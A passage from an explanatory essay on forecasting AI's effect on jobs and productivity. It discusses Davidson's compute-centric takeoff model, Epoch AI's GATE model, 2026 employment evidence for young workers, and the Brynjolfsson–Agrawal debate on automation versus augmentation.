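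This result may not generalise, because the translators did produce better work with larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute also saved more time for translators who were slow on an initial test without AI (21.1%) than for those who were fast (4.9%). A forecast based on average workers could therefore overstate how much experts benefit.

Merali used the second experiment to predict that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's method, which multiplies three numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the gain in output per hour on those tasks (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). But the second number should be the percentage of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time per task. Using 64% instead of 175% gives a predicted productivity gain of about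 7%.

### Growth models with compute thresholds

Some economic models forecast the automation of all work by assuming that each task requires a certain amount of effective compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson's definition therefore includes part of the employer's question, which the Direct Approach leaves out.

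Davidson guessed that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of tasks, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He interpolated between these two points to estimate the requirements for other shares of tasks. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, going from 20% to full automation would take eight years. Davidson then allowed for AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms, which shortened this to five years in his best-guess scenario. A simulation over many combinations of assumptions gave a median of about three years. After allowing for the model's limitations, including delays in deployment, he kept three years as his own median but gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

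Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, about twice as fast as in the eight-year calculation. At that rate, it would cross Davidson's gap in just under four years even without any acceleration from AI. But the size of the gap is Davidson's judgement, which he describes as only weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology. It is as hard to check in advance as Epoch's guess at the slowdown factor.

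Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, uses the same idea. The share of tasks that AI can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where C is effective compute, f₀ is the share already automated, C₀ is the compute at which further automation begins and T is the compute needed to automate everything. The formula applies between C₀ and T. If, for illustration, f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10³⁰ FLOP and T is 10³⁵ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 18% of tasks. AI could then do 46% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. A forecaster might be tempted to use the Direct Approach's requirement for a scientific paper as T, but T has to cover essentially every task in the economy.

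GATE then calculates how automation affects output. It treats tasks as complements, so doing much more of one task is of limited use if the others don't keep up. The next table shows the effect in a simple case where AI provides unlimited labour for the automated tasks and people do the rest. The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which is fairly strong complementarity.

| Share of tasks automated | Total labour input if displaced workers move to other tasks | Total labour input if they cannot move |
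| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

Even with unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks, the economy's effective labour input only doubles or quadruples. Output rises by less than that at first, because production also needs buildings, machines and land. The last tasks to be automated have by far the largest effect on growth, so the date of the first impressive examples of automation is of little use for predicting when growth will accelerate sharply.

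By default, Epoch AI's model lets displaced workers change tasks without delay, which Epoch AI acknowledges may give a relatively aggressive estimate. The model also assumes that a planner makes the best possible investments for society as a whole and that no new kinds of task appear. These simplifications make the model more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting a particular year.

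### Adoption and employment in 2026

So far, AI has spread widely without replacing workers on a large scale. Nearly half of US workers use it on the job, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Yet US employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, with growth even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Use by individual workers is a weak sign of automation, since someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user. Li and colleagues describe early adoption by firms as concentrated in large companies and standardised tasks, as we would expect given the cost of integration.

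The best evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP and found no general displacement, but the employment gap for young workers in highly exposed jobs had widened to 19%. The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. For example, it would be 19% if employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and rose by 10% in the comparison group.

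Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the original result, published in August 2025, held for workers aged 22 to 25 after controlling for other economic shocks, but that economists at Google attributed it to interest rates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the figures monthly, broken down by age and exposure, which should help show whether the gap closes when economic conditions change.

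Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. That pattern fits the idea that AI can do routine junior work but lacks the experience of senior staff. A hiring freeze for some other reason would produce the same pattern, because it mainly affects people who don't yet have a job. SIEPR mentions other studies that found weaker hiring of young exposed workers in the US and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline before then must have another cause. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these data.

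### Why capable AI does not replace workers one for one

The US occupational database lists an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation, according to Li and colleagues. If AI does half of each employee's tasks in an office of ten, five people could in principle do the rest. But this works only if one person can do the remaining duties of two, which may be impossible if both have to meet clients at the same time or if their duties require different qualifications.

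Some of the remaining tasks also limit how quickly the work can be finished. If a chemist spends 10% of a project writing, a model that can instantly write the paper shortens the project by at most 10%, because the laboratory work takes as long as before.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Li and colleagues cite a study by Hampole and others of AI exposure within firms. Higher average exposure reduced the demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could increase it, because workers moved to the remaining tasks. They also cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that removing the least skilled parts of a job raises its wages but reduces employment among the people who did those parts, while removing the expert parts lowers wages and lets more people do the job.

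Finally, cheaper work can lead customers to buy more of it, so equally capable AI can either reduce or increase the number of workers needed. Suppose AI lets translators produce 50% more per hour, labour is their only cost, and customers receive the whole saving, so the price falls by a third. If demand responds weakly to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, the number of translators needed falls by 18%. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it rises by 22%.

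### Whether imitation is the right aim

The methods above try to predict what AI will do to human work, while *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is more concerned with what developers should try to build. Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like AI could bring higher productivity, more leisure and a better understanding of the mind. But he argues that machines that copy what people already do weaken workers' bargaining power by making them easier to replace, whereas machines that help people do new things make them more valuable. In his view, technologists, executives and policymakers all have "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation".

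Brynjolfsson's objection to imitation as a goal doesn't affect the Direct Approach's upper bound, because imitation could be enough to automate a task even if it is a bad idea. But if developers followed his advice, the date when they could afford to imitate an expert would be less useful for predicting what happens to the expert's job.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one task can often help people with their other tasks, or make whole jobs accessible to them. Satellite navigation, for instance, automated route-finding. Experienced taxi drivers lost an advantage, but many people who didn't know the streets could now drive for a living. The economists think the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks AI takes over, and that automation can expand job opportunities by changing which skills earn a premium.

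The reply is a convincing objection to judging a technology by whether its designers set out to copy people. But it doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power, which becomes more serious as AI takes over more of the tasks that displaced workers could move to. In Merali's second experiment, people made the best models' work worse, which weakens the assumption that keeping people involved in a task improves the result.
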